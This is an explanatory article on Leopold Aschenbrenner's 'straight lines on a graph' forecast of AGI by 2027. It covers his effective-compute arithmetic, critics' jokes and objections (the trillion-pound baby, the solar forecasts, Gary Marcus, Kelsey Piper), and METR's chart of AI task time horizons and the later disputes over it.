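# "Straight lines on a graph": the Situational Awareness refrain, its memes and the dispute over extending AI trends

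## The sentence and the chart it describes

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. Its best-known claim is that AI able to do an AI researcher's job could plausibly exist by 2027, and that anyone could see this coming by extending a few steady trends. Aschenbrenner described this method as "believing in straight lines on a graph". The phrase became a slogan among supporters and a joke among critics, who disagree about how far into the future forecasters should extend past rates of change.

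Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen as valedictorian, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as leaking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, wrote that he had come to respect Aschenbrenner on that team, and called the series "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". The later chapters of the 165-page series deal with superintelligence, electricity supply, espionage and rivalry with China, and all rely on the forecast in the first. When the series appeared,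 Aschenbrenner had already founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

The sentence comes near the start of that first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, immediately before the chart. Aschenbrenner first recalls the people who foresaw the progress that led to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while others scoffed, and says "all they did was trust the trendlines". He then calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is how he defines AGI. Accepting this, he writes, doesn't require believing in science fiction; "it just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

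Aschenbrenner returns to the line several times. He describes the steady improvement in algorithms as "a straight line on a graph. Trust the trendline." Near the end of the chapter, he writes that taking AGI by 2027 seriously "requires no esoteric beliefs, merely trend extrapolation of straight lines". The introduction to *Situational Awareness* (2024) says that the few hundred people who understand what is coming once looked crazy, "but they trusted the trendlines". Axios put "Trust the trendlines" first among its ten takeaways. The refrain covers claims of very different sizes, from a fall in the computation needed for a given level of performance to the arrival of a machine that can replace its own designers.

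### Why exponential growth looks straight

The chart has years along the bottom and *effective compute* up the side. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how little of that compute a training method needs to reach a given performance. If a new method reaches the old performance with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold, just as it would with ten times the training compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses an equivalent definition from the research organisation Epoch AI, which is how much bigger the training run would have to be to match a model's performance if training methods had not improved.

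The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal multiplications rather than the equal additions of an ordinary axis. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of about 3.16 every year therefore appears as a straight line.

| Year | Quantity | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.5 |
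| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

On the ordinary axis, the rise in the last year is over thirty times the rise in the first, so the curve looks flat and then steep. On the logarithmic axis, it climbs half a unit every year. If y = a·bᵗ, then log y = log a + t·log b, which is the equation of a straight line with slope log b. Aschenbrenner measures height on the logarithmic axis in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold increase, and half an OOM is the factor of 3.16 in the table.

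A straight line on a logarithmic chart means only that the growth rate has stayed constant. The logarithmic scale also makes large differences look small. Aschenbrenner rounds the growth of training compute to half an OOM a year, or a hundredfold in four years. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts it at four to five times a year, which is 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. The two lines would be hard to tell apart by eye, but over four years Epoch AI's rate multiplies compute by roughly 250 to 600 instead of 100.

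### The sum

Aschenbrenner calls his procedure "counting the OOMs". He first counts the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about 4×10²¹ FLOP to train, and that GPT-4 took between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵. These estimates give an increase of 2,000 to 10,000 times; Aschenbrenner writes 3,000 to 10,000, or about 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He adds 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms, then does the same for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

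| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) is a factor of 100,000, and Aschenbrenner concludes that people should expect another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

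The best guess of 5 OOMs is one more than the two headline trends give. Compute and efficiency each grow by half an OOM a year, which adds up to 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times, over four years. Aschenbrenner puts efficiency at 2 OOMs, so the fifth has to come from a third OOM of compute, which he calls plausible rather than very likely.

Part of the explanation is the period being counted. In a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner starts the compute trend in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. From then to the end of 2027 is five years and four months, which at half an OOM a year gives about 2.7 OOMs, or 3 when rounded. Epoch AI's steeper slope would have a similar effect, adding 2.4 to 2.8 OOMs in exactly four years. Rounding the total to 5 is therefore defensible, but the unrounded figure is closer to 4.7, and one of its two parts covers more than four years.

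The fifth OOM matters more than a rounding difference usually would. Aschenbrenner counts at least 4.5 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so 4 more would fall short of repeating that jump. The fifth would also be by far the most expensive. In his cluster chapter, he equates 2 OOMs above GPT-4, around 2026, with about a million Nvidia H100 chips, tens of billions of dollars and a gigawatt of power. He expects the next OOM around 2028 and equates it with ten million chips, hundreds of billions of dollars and as much electricity as a small or medium US state uses.

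The two columns also differ in how much of the gain comes from raw compute. Compute supplied most of the past gain, partly because OpenAI could still scale up quickly between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It went from a smaller experiment to filling a whole data centre, and gained about 2 OOMs in a year. Aschenbrenner calls this "an unusual overhang" and does not expect it again. The coming jump will match the past one only if algorithms contribute a larger share.

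Aschenbrenner illustrates the total by saying that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of that level in a minute. The arithmetic is right, since ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, and dividing by 100,000 (5 OOMs) gives 1.3. With 4 OOMs the answer would be thirteen minutes, and with 3, the bottom of his range, a little over two hours. But the comparison describes total capacity. A training run consists of many steps that have to happen in order, so a thousand times as many chips will not finish it a thousand times sooner. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a note, suggesting that the reality might be more like training 1,440 such models in a day.

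### From compute to a researcher

Even if the sum is right, Aschenbrenner needs three things to be true to get from 100,000 times more effective compute to a machine that does research. The inputs must keep growing as they have, models' abilities must rise predictably with the inputs, and those abilities must be measurable on a human scale. On his scale, GPT-2 was a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and the AI researcher comes next. Of the three assumptions, only the growth of inputs is a line on his graph.

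For training compute, that line is based on good data, but its slope has changed before. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier study of the same quantity, found growth of about tenfold a year, or one OOM. Epoch AI sees signs of a slowdown at the frontier around 2018 and describes growth since then as about fourfold a year. Extending the older line would have given estimates that were far too high within a few years.

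Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, since researchers infer it from how well models perform. Aschenbrenner's best evidence is ImageNet, a test of image recognition, on which efficiency improved by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. For language models he cites a similar estimate from Epoch AI and warns that its error bars are wider because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their methods. Epoch AI's later *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the rate as still an open problem and notes that some innovations depend on scale. If an improvement helps only in very large training runs, compute and efficiency are not independent quantities that can simply be added, and a shortfall in compute would also reduce efficiency gains.

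Other graphs link inputs to abilities. "With each OOM of effective compute, models predictably, reliably get better", Aschenbrenner writes, referring to the scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to a model's error in predicting text. He says the pattern holds over more than 15 OOMs. He adds that performance on practical tasks also scales smoothly once one finds "the right log-log graph", as with coding problems over 6 OOMs of compute. These graphs have compute rather than time on the horizontal axis, and that axis is logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* gives a less encouraging reading of such an axis when it measures the compute that models use to answer questions. If a score rises in a straight line against a logarithmic input, each further percentage point requires multiplying the compute.

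One of Aschenbrenner's favourite examples also shows how extending a trend can mislead. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When its makers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5%, and the makers reasoned that *if scaling trends continued*, bigger models alone would be an impractical route to strong results. Within a year the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. Aschenbrenner rightly presents this as a case of sceptics betting against deep learning and losing, but the sceptics had also extended a trend. Their line took no account of better methods, and they could not have learned from the 2021 data which line to use instead.

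The human scale is the weakest of the three supports, and Aschenbrenner himself calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". Unlike an OOM, the distance from a high-schooler to a researcher has no definition, at least not in units of compute. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter objected that models do some things far better than high-schoolers and fail at others any high-schooler can do, so putting both on one axis hides what matters. Later models have largely overtaken his examples, but his objection to the single axis does not depend on them. Aschenbrenner also applies the labels somewhat loosely. He writes that GPT-4's "raw intelligence is (mostly) there" and that most of its failures come from obvious ways in which it is still held back. His label therefore describes what GPT-4 could do in better circumstances, which is difficult to check against what it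 did.

His word for removing those handicaps is *unhobbling*. It covers any change that lets a model use abilities it already has, such as training it on human ratings of its answers, letting it reason step by step, giving it tools, or wrapping it in software that makes it plan and check its work. The gains can be large. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software-engineering tasks, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while an agent called Devin solved 14 to 23%. On agent tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the released version 20%, and a version with better training and tools nearly 40%.

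None of this is on the chart, which covers "only the scaleup in base models" according to its caption. Aschenbrenner grants that unhobbling is the hardest part to quantify, but he does try to convert one gain, longer thinking time, into an equivalent amount of training. Models in 2024 could usefully think for the equivalent of a few minutes. If they could work for months, they would use 4 OOMs more computation per problem. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking time could replace 1 OOM of training. If the same rate held for language models, which is far from certain, 4 OOMs of thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

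That is a guess from a board game, but the forecast depends on something like it. The original claim was that models would do the work of a researcher, which means staying on a project for weeks, using a computer and recovering from mistakes. That claim could turn out false even if all the straight lines continue. If unhobbling disappoints, Aschenbrenner writes, "we are stuck with merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

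### Error bars, the data wall and "this decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner writes towards the end of the chapter that "the error bars are large". He gives no probability for AGI by 2027, and his wording varies from "strikingly plausible" to "We are on course for AGI by 2027". Kannegieter complained that he puts such qualifiers behind much firmer headlines. But the qualifiers are specific, and the forecast could have failed because of one of them.

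The "data wall" is the shortage of training data. Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Common Crawl, a large copy of the public web, contains about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit is almost gone by about sixteen passes. Aschenbrenner accepts that without a new approach, progress would level off regardless of spending, and he sees "a very real chance things stall out".

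His reasons for expecting a way around the shortage of data are mostly indirect. Industry insiders sounded confident. He argued that more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn a great deal from one textbook by working through problems and discussing them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself, and he thought language models might improve in a similar way. He could cite no results because the laboratories were keeping theirs secret. Epoch AI's later *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives him firmer support. It counts images, audio and video as well as text, and estimates that by 2030 there will be enough data for training runs of at least 6×10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 1,500 times the upper figure for GPT-4, and just about enough for even the third OOM of compute.

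The addendum "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust" contains the most interesting reservation. Aschenbrenner used to doubt short timelines because singling out the present decade seemed arbitrary. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be about how many *OOMs* AGI requires, not how many *years*. If the answer were equally likely to lie anywhere in the 15 OOMs from the start of the 2020s, this decade would receive at least two thirds of the probability, because he expects it to cover more than 10 of them. Moore's law, the old pace of improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. At that pace, the remaining 5 would take 33 to 50 years.

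He expects this slowdown because most of the current growth comes from one-time gains. Companies can go from million-dollar training runs to clusters costing a hundred billion or even a trillion dollars, but after that their spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. At the 2% a year he assumes, another tenfold increase would take well over a century. Designers can specialise chips for AI only once. The laboratories can hire most of the world's technical talent, but after that the research workforce will grow slowly too. If AGI has not arrived within five to ten years, he writes, "it might be a long way out".

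One reader, commenting on Aaronson's post, enjoyed watching Aschenbrenner go from trusting the trendline to conceding that there are walls after all. The two positions are compatible, since the forecast requires the growth to last only until the end of 2027. But the reasoning behind them differs. Elsewhere in the chapter, he argues that because algorithmic progress has been steady for over a decade, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks it will suddenly stop. In the addendum, he works out how long the growth can last from budgets, chip design and hiring, without relying on how straight the line has been so far.

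## Two jokes about extending a trend: the trillion-pound baby and the solar forecasts

Before Aschenbrenner's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander made a version of the argument that anyone who doubts a steady trend carries the burden of proof. He made it in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), after a conference on why research seemed to be getting less productive. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb had found that the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, but that sustaining this rate took eighteen times as many researchers as in 1971. Alexander thought people should have expected steady progress to require exponentially growing effort. Someone objected that the effort cannot grow forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. He replied that his "Gods Of Straight Lines" would beat the "Gods Of The Copybook Headings", Rudyard Kipling's name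 for old common-sense maxims.

His main example was a futurist in 1970 who hears of Moore's law, works out that it would put a million transistors on a chip within twenty years, and scoffs. "Common sense was wrong and the trendline was right", Alexander wrote. He was more cautious than the phrase about gods suggests. He granted that Moore's law seemed to be slowing by 2018 and that the Industrial Revolution had shifted every long-run trend for the better. He claimed only that people who say an exponential trend can't continue have a bad record. The trends he described also depended on ever more researchers, and he suggested machines as a future source, citing a survey in which AI experts expected them to start doing science in about thirty years. Aschenbrenner also combines extended trends with machines that do research, but he expects those machines much sooner.

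Alexander "would not want to bet against" his gods, and Aschenbrenner used the same metaphor when he wrote that "you should never bet against deep learning". In December 2018 another blogger, in a post also called *Is science slowing down*, wondered why progress should look so straight and compared the effect to hindsight bias. The comparison is useful because someone looking back over a century can pick a measure that happened to grow steadily, whereas a forecaster has to choose one in advance.

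Aschenbrenner's version spread within days of the essay's release on 4 June 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called straight lines on a graph "a central theme throughout" the interview in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. In a later post, *The Leopold Model*, he summed up the technical case: "All this requires is following straight lines on graphs". He had less faith than Aschenbrenner that the lines would continue, or that they would mean in practice what Aschenbrenner thought. Axios opened its list of takeaways with "Trust the trendlines" but ended by saying that the wider consensus among experts was against the idea that AGI would develop out of language models. The slogan therefore reached many people through writers who did not endorse it. The chart spread too, and by 13 June a commenter in *You can see the future first in San Francisco* (2024),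 a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, had identified Aschenbrenner as "the guy with the Dumb Graph".

### Forty doublings

In the critics' favourite joke, a proud parent whose baby has doubled in weight in three months calculates that it will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds at age ten.

The joke is probably older than the essay. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, dismissed Aschenbrenner's chart as "trillion pound baby stuff" in *AGI by 2027?* (Marcus, 2024), a day after the chart's publication. He did not explain the reference, evidently expecting his readers to know it. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread remembered the joke from a Mastodon post, and apologised for having no source.

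The arithmetic is correct. Ten years contain forty three-month periods, and forty doublings multiply a weight by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Dividing 7.5 trillion pounds by that gives a birth weight of 6.8 pounds, slightly below the typical 7 pounds 2 ounces for girls and 7 pounds 6 ounces for boys given in The Conversation's *Sixteen-pound baby born in Brazil*. According to *Growth parameters* (Guyther, 2013), a note for doctors, real babies take about four months to double their birth weight. They reach three times their birth weight at one year and four times at two, and then gain about five pounds a year until adolescence.

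| Age | Weight if it doubles every three months | Typical weight from the same start |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 6.8 lb | 6.8 lb |
| 1 year | 109 lb | 20 lb |
| 2 years | 1,740 lb | 27 lb |
| 10 years | 7.5 trillion lb | 67 lb |

By the tenth birthday, the forecast is about 11 orders of magnitude too high. It becomes inaccurate almost immediately, because the second doubling takes twenty months and the third takes more than five years. On a logarithmic chart, a baby's weight bends away from the straight line well before the first birthday.

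Most of the absurdity comes from the doubling. A reader of the webcomic xkcd once asked how tall people would be if they kept growing as fast as in their first month. Infants grow about 4.4 centimetres in that month, and adding the same amount every month would produce a ten-year-old just under six metres tall. That is still ridiculous, but it is only about four times the real height. Repeated addition and repeated multiplication give very different results, and a single early measurement doesn't show which one to use.

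The joke is a rather weak objection to Aschenbrenner's line for effective compute. The parent has seen one doubling and predicts thirty-nine more. Aschenbrenner counted 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which is fifteen to twenty doublings. He predicted about seventeen more, extending the trend by roughly its own length.

The joke works better as an objection to the inference that more compute will lead to a machine that does research. People laugh at the baby forecast because they know how big ten-year-olds are from seeing other children, not from the chart. Neither optimists nor sceptics about AI have earlier cases like that to cite, either of an AI that became a researcher or of one that stopped improving.

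### Marcus's objections

Marcus had planned to write about how naive the chart was, but found that "somebody else has beaten me to it". He posted a parody of the chart without naming the parody's maker and added "a few words" of his own. Under the post, one reader linked to another xkcd cartoon and a second wrote, in mock scripture, "line goeth up! Only up!" A third quoted "believing in straight lines" as an example of the poor critical thinking he feared would ruin AI research.

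Marcus first objected to calling GPT-4 a smart high-schooler because he would not have hired it as a lifeguard or in a grocery store, even if it had a robot body. That was true but hardly relevant to a forecast about research done at a computer. He also pointed out that bright high-schoolers do original work for science fairs, which GPT-4 did not. Later systems have gone far beyond that standard. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

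"Jagged" in that title means that models do not have a single level of ability. This part of his complaint still holds, and Kannegieter shared it. The MetaFilter thread contains an example taken from the writer Max Read. A farmer has to cross a river with a sheep, in a boat with room for both of them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had the farmer take the sheep across, come back and then take the sheep across again. A system that writes competent term papers but gets this wrong does not match children of any age.

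The school labels also ignore that a preschooler can grow into a researcher by studying, whereas engineers had to train a new model to improve on GPT-2. Mowshowitz sent Aschenbrenner a draft of his analysis, and they agreed that the comparison with human development was flawed. Mowshowitz thought it was more flawed than Aschenbrenner did, but still thought it had a decent chance of leading to roughly the right answer.

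Marcus's best point concerns the chart's two vertical scales, with effective compute on the left and a ladder from preschooler to AI researcher on the right. He wrote that this arrangement "presupposes its own conclusion" and that the numbers were arbitrary. He was wrong about the left-hand scale, which has a definition and which outsiders can estimate. But Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, made the same complaint about the right-hand scale in *Where AI predictions go wrong* (Piper, 2024), her 7 June review of the essay. She called that scale "completely invented" and asked why the automated researcher should be six OOMs above GPT-4 instead of five, seven or ten. She also quoted the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had told Aschenbrenner that AGI by 2027 was plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out".

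The essay doesn't include the missing measurement, and nobody has supplied it since, so this objection stands. Its effect on the date depends on how long the growth lasts. Suppose effective compute has grown by one OOM a year since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and continues to do so, as the two headline trends imply. The automated researcher then arrives in 2027 if it is 5 OOMs above GPT-4, in 2029 if it is 7 OOMs above, and in 2032 if it is 10. While growth continues at that pace, even a bad guess about the scale shifts the date by only a few years. But Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow sharply once companies have used up the one-time gains in spending and chip design, and if the researcher lies beyond that point, the same kind of error could shift the date by decades.

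Marcus also wrote that "every data point there is imaginary". This is unfair to the estimates of training compute for past models. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 spans a factor of five, but that is only 0.7 OOMs on a chart that covers about ten. The complaint does apply to the labels beside the points. One of Marcus's readers misread the chart, taking GPT-4's position, about a hundred times higher than GPT-3's, to mean that it must have 17.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but effective compute does not determine a model's size.

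Marcus's broadest objection was that the chart rested on the assumption that progress would continue, despite unsolved problems with reasoning, planning and hallucination (stating false things as fact) and likely shortages of data and energy. Aschenbrenner does discuss the data shortage, and he devotes much of a later chapter to electricity. He says almost nothing about hallucination. Kannegieter found the word only once in 165 pages.

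Alexander described an earlier round of this argument in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had failed many of the questions Marcus put to it. GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, did significantly better, and Marcus then found other questions that it failed. Piper, a reporter, bookmarked confident statements that language models could not do some complex reasoning task, and reasonably often found that GPT-4 or a close rival already could. These experiences are good evidence against predicting that any particular flaw will last. They are weaker evidence for the forecast that a machine will replace researchers, because a researcher has to work for weeks with no supervisor to catch mistakes, and Marcus kept finding new mistakes.

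The easiest objection to test was that progress had already fallen behind the curve. Marcus noted that GPT-4 existed in August 2022 and said he could think of no measure on which a 2024 model beat it by as much as it had beaten the best models of 2020. This was a reasonable reading of the public evidence in June 2024, and Aschenbrenner could answer it only with predictions about what bigger clusters and unhobbling would deliver. Later models have made the objection obsolete, as the olympiad medals alone show. But much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length before answering, which Aschenbrenner counted as unhobbling and not as part of the trend line he had drawn.

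This partly explains why Marcus could keep making the same argument. Marcus (2025) wrote in Fortune that the most underreported story in AI was that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, after investment of about half a trillion dollars. Aschenbrenner's forecast had never relied on pure scaling, since it also counted on better algorithms and unhobbling. In 2024, Marcus did agree with him on one point, that the world was badly unprepared for AGI whenever it came. He recommended reading the manuscript for that and ignoring the "sensationalist timelines".

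### The solar forecasts

People who expected AI progress to continue posted their own chart, which Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made in 2017 and has updated every year. It compares the actual growth of solar power with successive forecasts from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Piper (2024) explained in *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI* that solar installations had grown by about 25% a year, while for more than a decade the agency had often predicted that they would level off or even fall.

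Growth of 25% a year means a doubling about every three years and a ninefold increase in ten. A forecast of no growth will be only 20% too low after one year, which is easy to excuse, but too low by a factor of nine after a decade. The chart is so damaging because the agency kept making this mistake. Growth continued after each forecast that it would stop, so the next forecast started from a higher level.

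In June 2018, well before the AI dispute, Hoekstra wrote in the column *Tomorrow is Good* that exponential trends are easy to calculate "but difficult to believe". He had learned this in 1990 from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted the rise of computers and the internet by analysing exponential growth. In his sentence, Aschenbrenner also makes belief the hard part.

As an argument about AI, the solar chart has a selection problem. It became famous because solar power kept growing, and nobody would have a reason to post a chart of forecasters who correctly predicted that a technology would level off. The charts in circulation are therefore a poor guide to how often sceptics are wrong. Solar power also grows much more slowly. At 25% a year, it takes about ten years to grow by one OOM, while Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by that much every year. Over the whole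 period in which the forecasts were too low, solar power grew by a smaller factor than he predicted for effective compute in any two years.

Piper's article, which is about AI scaling in general rather than Aschenbrenner's essay, describes people "posting dueling variants" of the solar chart and the baby. Those who believed that bigger models would keep getting better accused their critics of repeating the IEA's mistake. The critics replied that forecasting continued improvement was hardly more serious than forecasting a trillion-pound baby. Piper thought each picture showed a real mistake, but that nobody could use either one to work out which mistake they were making about AI.

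Piper used Covid-19 as an example of how to forecast better. In late January 2020, the Washington Post called flu a much bigger threat because far more people had it, overlooking the fact that Covid cases were multiplying. Anyone who understood contagion could see that the virus was dangerous, and also that it would stop spreading at the latest when it ran out of people to infect. The curve usually flattened well before that, because people changed their behaviour when local hospitals filled up. Forecasting the pandemic therefore required estimating how contagious the virus was and how likely it was to be contained, just as forecasting solar power required knowing how factories make panels and why costs kept falling. Piper wrote that the question about AI could not be settled by drawing trend lines, "nor can it be answered by mocking trend lines".

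Piper's advice to study the details is sensible, but the solar case does not fit it very well. The IEA specialises in energy, yet she wrote that it would have done better by "just drawing a straight trend line". Detailed knowledge seems to help only when it includes what is driving the growth. A forecaster who does not know that may be safer extending the line than trusting a hunch that it must soon bend, at least over a few doublings.

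AI progress is also harder to measure than a baby's weight or a country's solar capacity. Piper wrote in June 2024 that there were no measurements of general reasoning good enough to describe its growth as a trend line at all. People inside the leading laboratories reported large improvements with each bigger model, while outsiders had to sift through papers that, in her experience, tended to overhype their results.

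## The chart of AI task lengths and the dispute over when growth levels off

In March 2025 METR published a chart plotting a measure of models' abilities against time, close to what Piper had found missing nine months earlier. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated each model by the length of software task it could complete with a 50% success rate, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a logarithmic axis the points fell close to a straight line, and people soon applied Aschenbrenner's phrase to them. Nathan Witkin, who attacked the method in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, quoted a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

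### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure task length, METR put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

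Models then attempt the same tasks, and software scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which that chance is one half, whatever β is. The horizon for an 80% chance of success is roughly five times shorter. The curve is S-shaped, but it describes one model across many tasks, so its shape has no bearing on whether progress levels off.

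A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times used to measure task length come from people new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

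### A line that steepened

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the first paper, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Rounded to an hour and doubled every seven months, as in the first trend, that would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, twenty months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, described the longest tasks as about a working week, or nearer 40 hours. The first trend's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of roughly four to six.

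| METR's estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | current rate | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The line is not straight, because its slope doubled from half an order of magnitude a year to a whole one. The three January figures also depend on which year the count started from, which would hardly matter on a straight line. The looser claim that growth has been at least exponential still holds. That was enough to embarrass people who expected a stall, but it is less useful for predicting dates. Kwa and colleagues had extended their trend to tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. That target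 is 2.6 doublings away from 27 hours and 2.1 away from 40 hours. Growth would reach it between July and September 2027 at the current pace, or in the first half of 2028 at the original pace, and all of these dates fall before the predicted period begins.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted the tenfold annual growth early in 2026 and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once this training took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November.

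Part of the steepening may come from the tasks used to test the models. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, its estimates of task length fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. This made the line steeper, although the models were the same. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks in the November report extend the range, but their human times are again mostly estimates, as Faisal noted.

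Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both cover the same distance on the chart. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid progress of 2024 was probably within this easier range, though the rise beyond one hour was not.

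### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Witkin worried that people were using the chart to imply that models might soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Others have examined the statistics. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a co-author of METR's paper has answered critics of the methodology by arguing that the paper's central findings still hold.

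He has a good case, at least about the growth rate. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, and since log 2h = log 2 + log h, the whole line moves up by log 2 and keeps its slope. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point about tenfold errors. Such an error would delay any given milestone by 3.3 doublings, or almost two years at the original pace and one year at the current one.

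ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by varying how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data to check.

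### Converts and their failed guesses

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, doubts that arguments like these persuade anyone. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he writes that most people start out suspicious of extending trends and "eventually have the intuition beaten into them". They make implicit guesses and then notice that the trend line was more accurate. He admits that his essay provides little direct evidence for the intuition.

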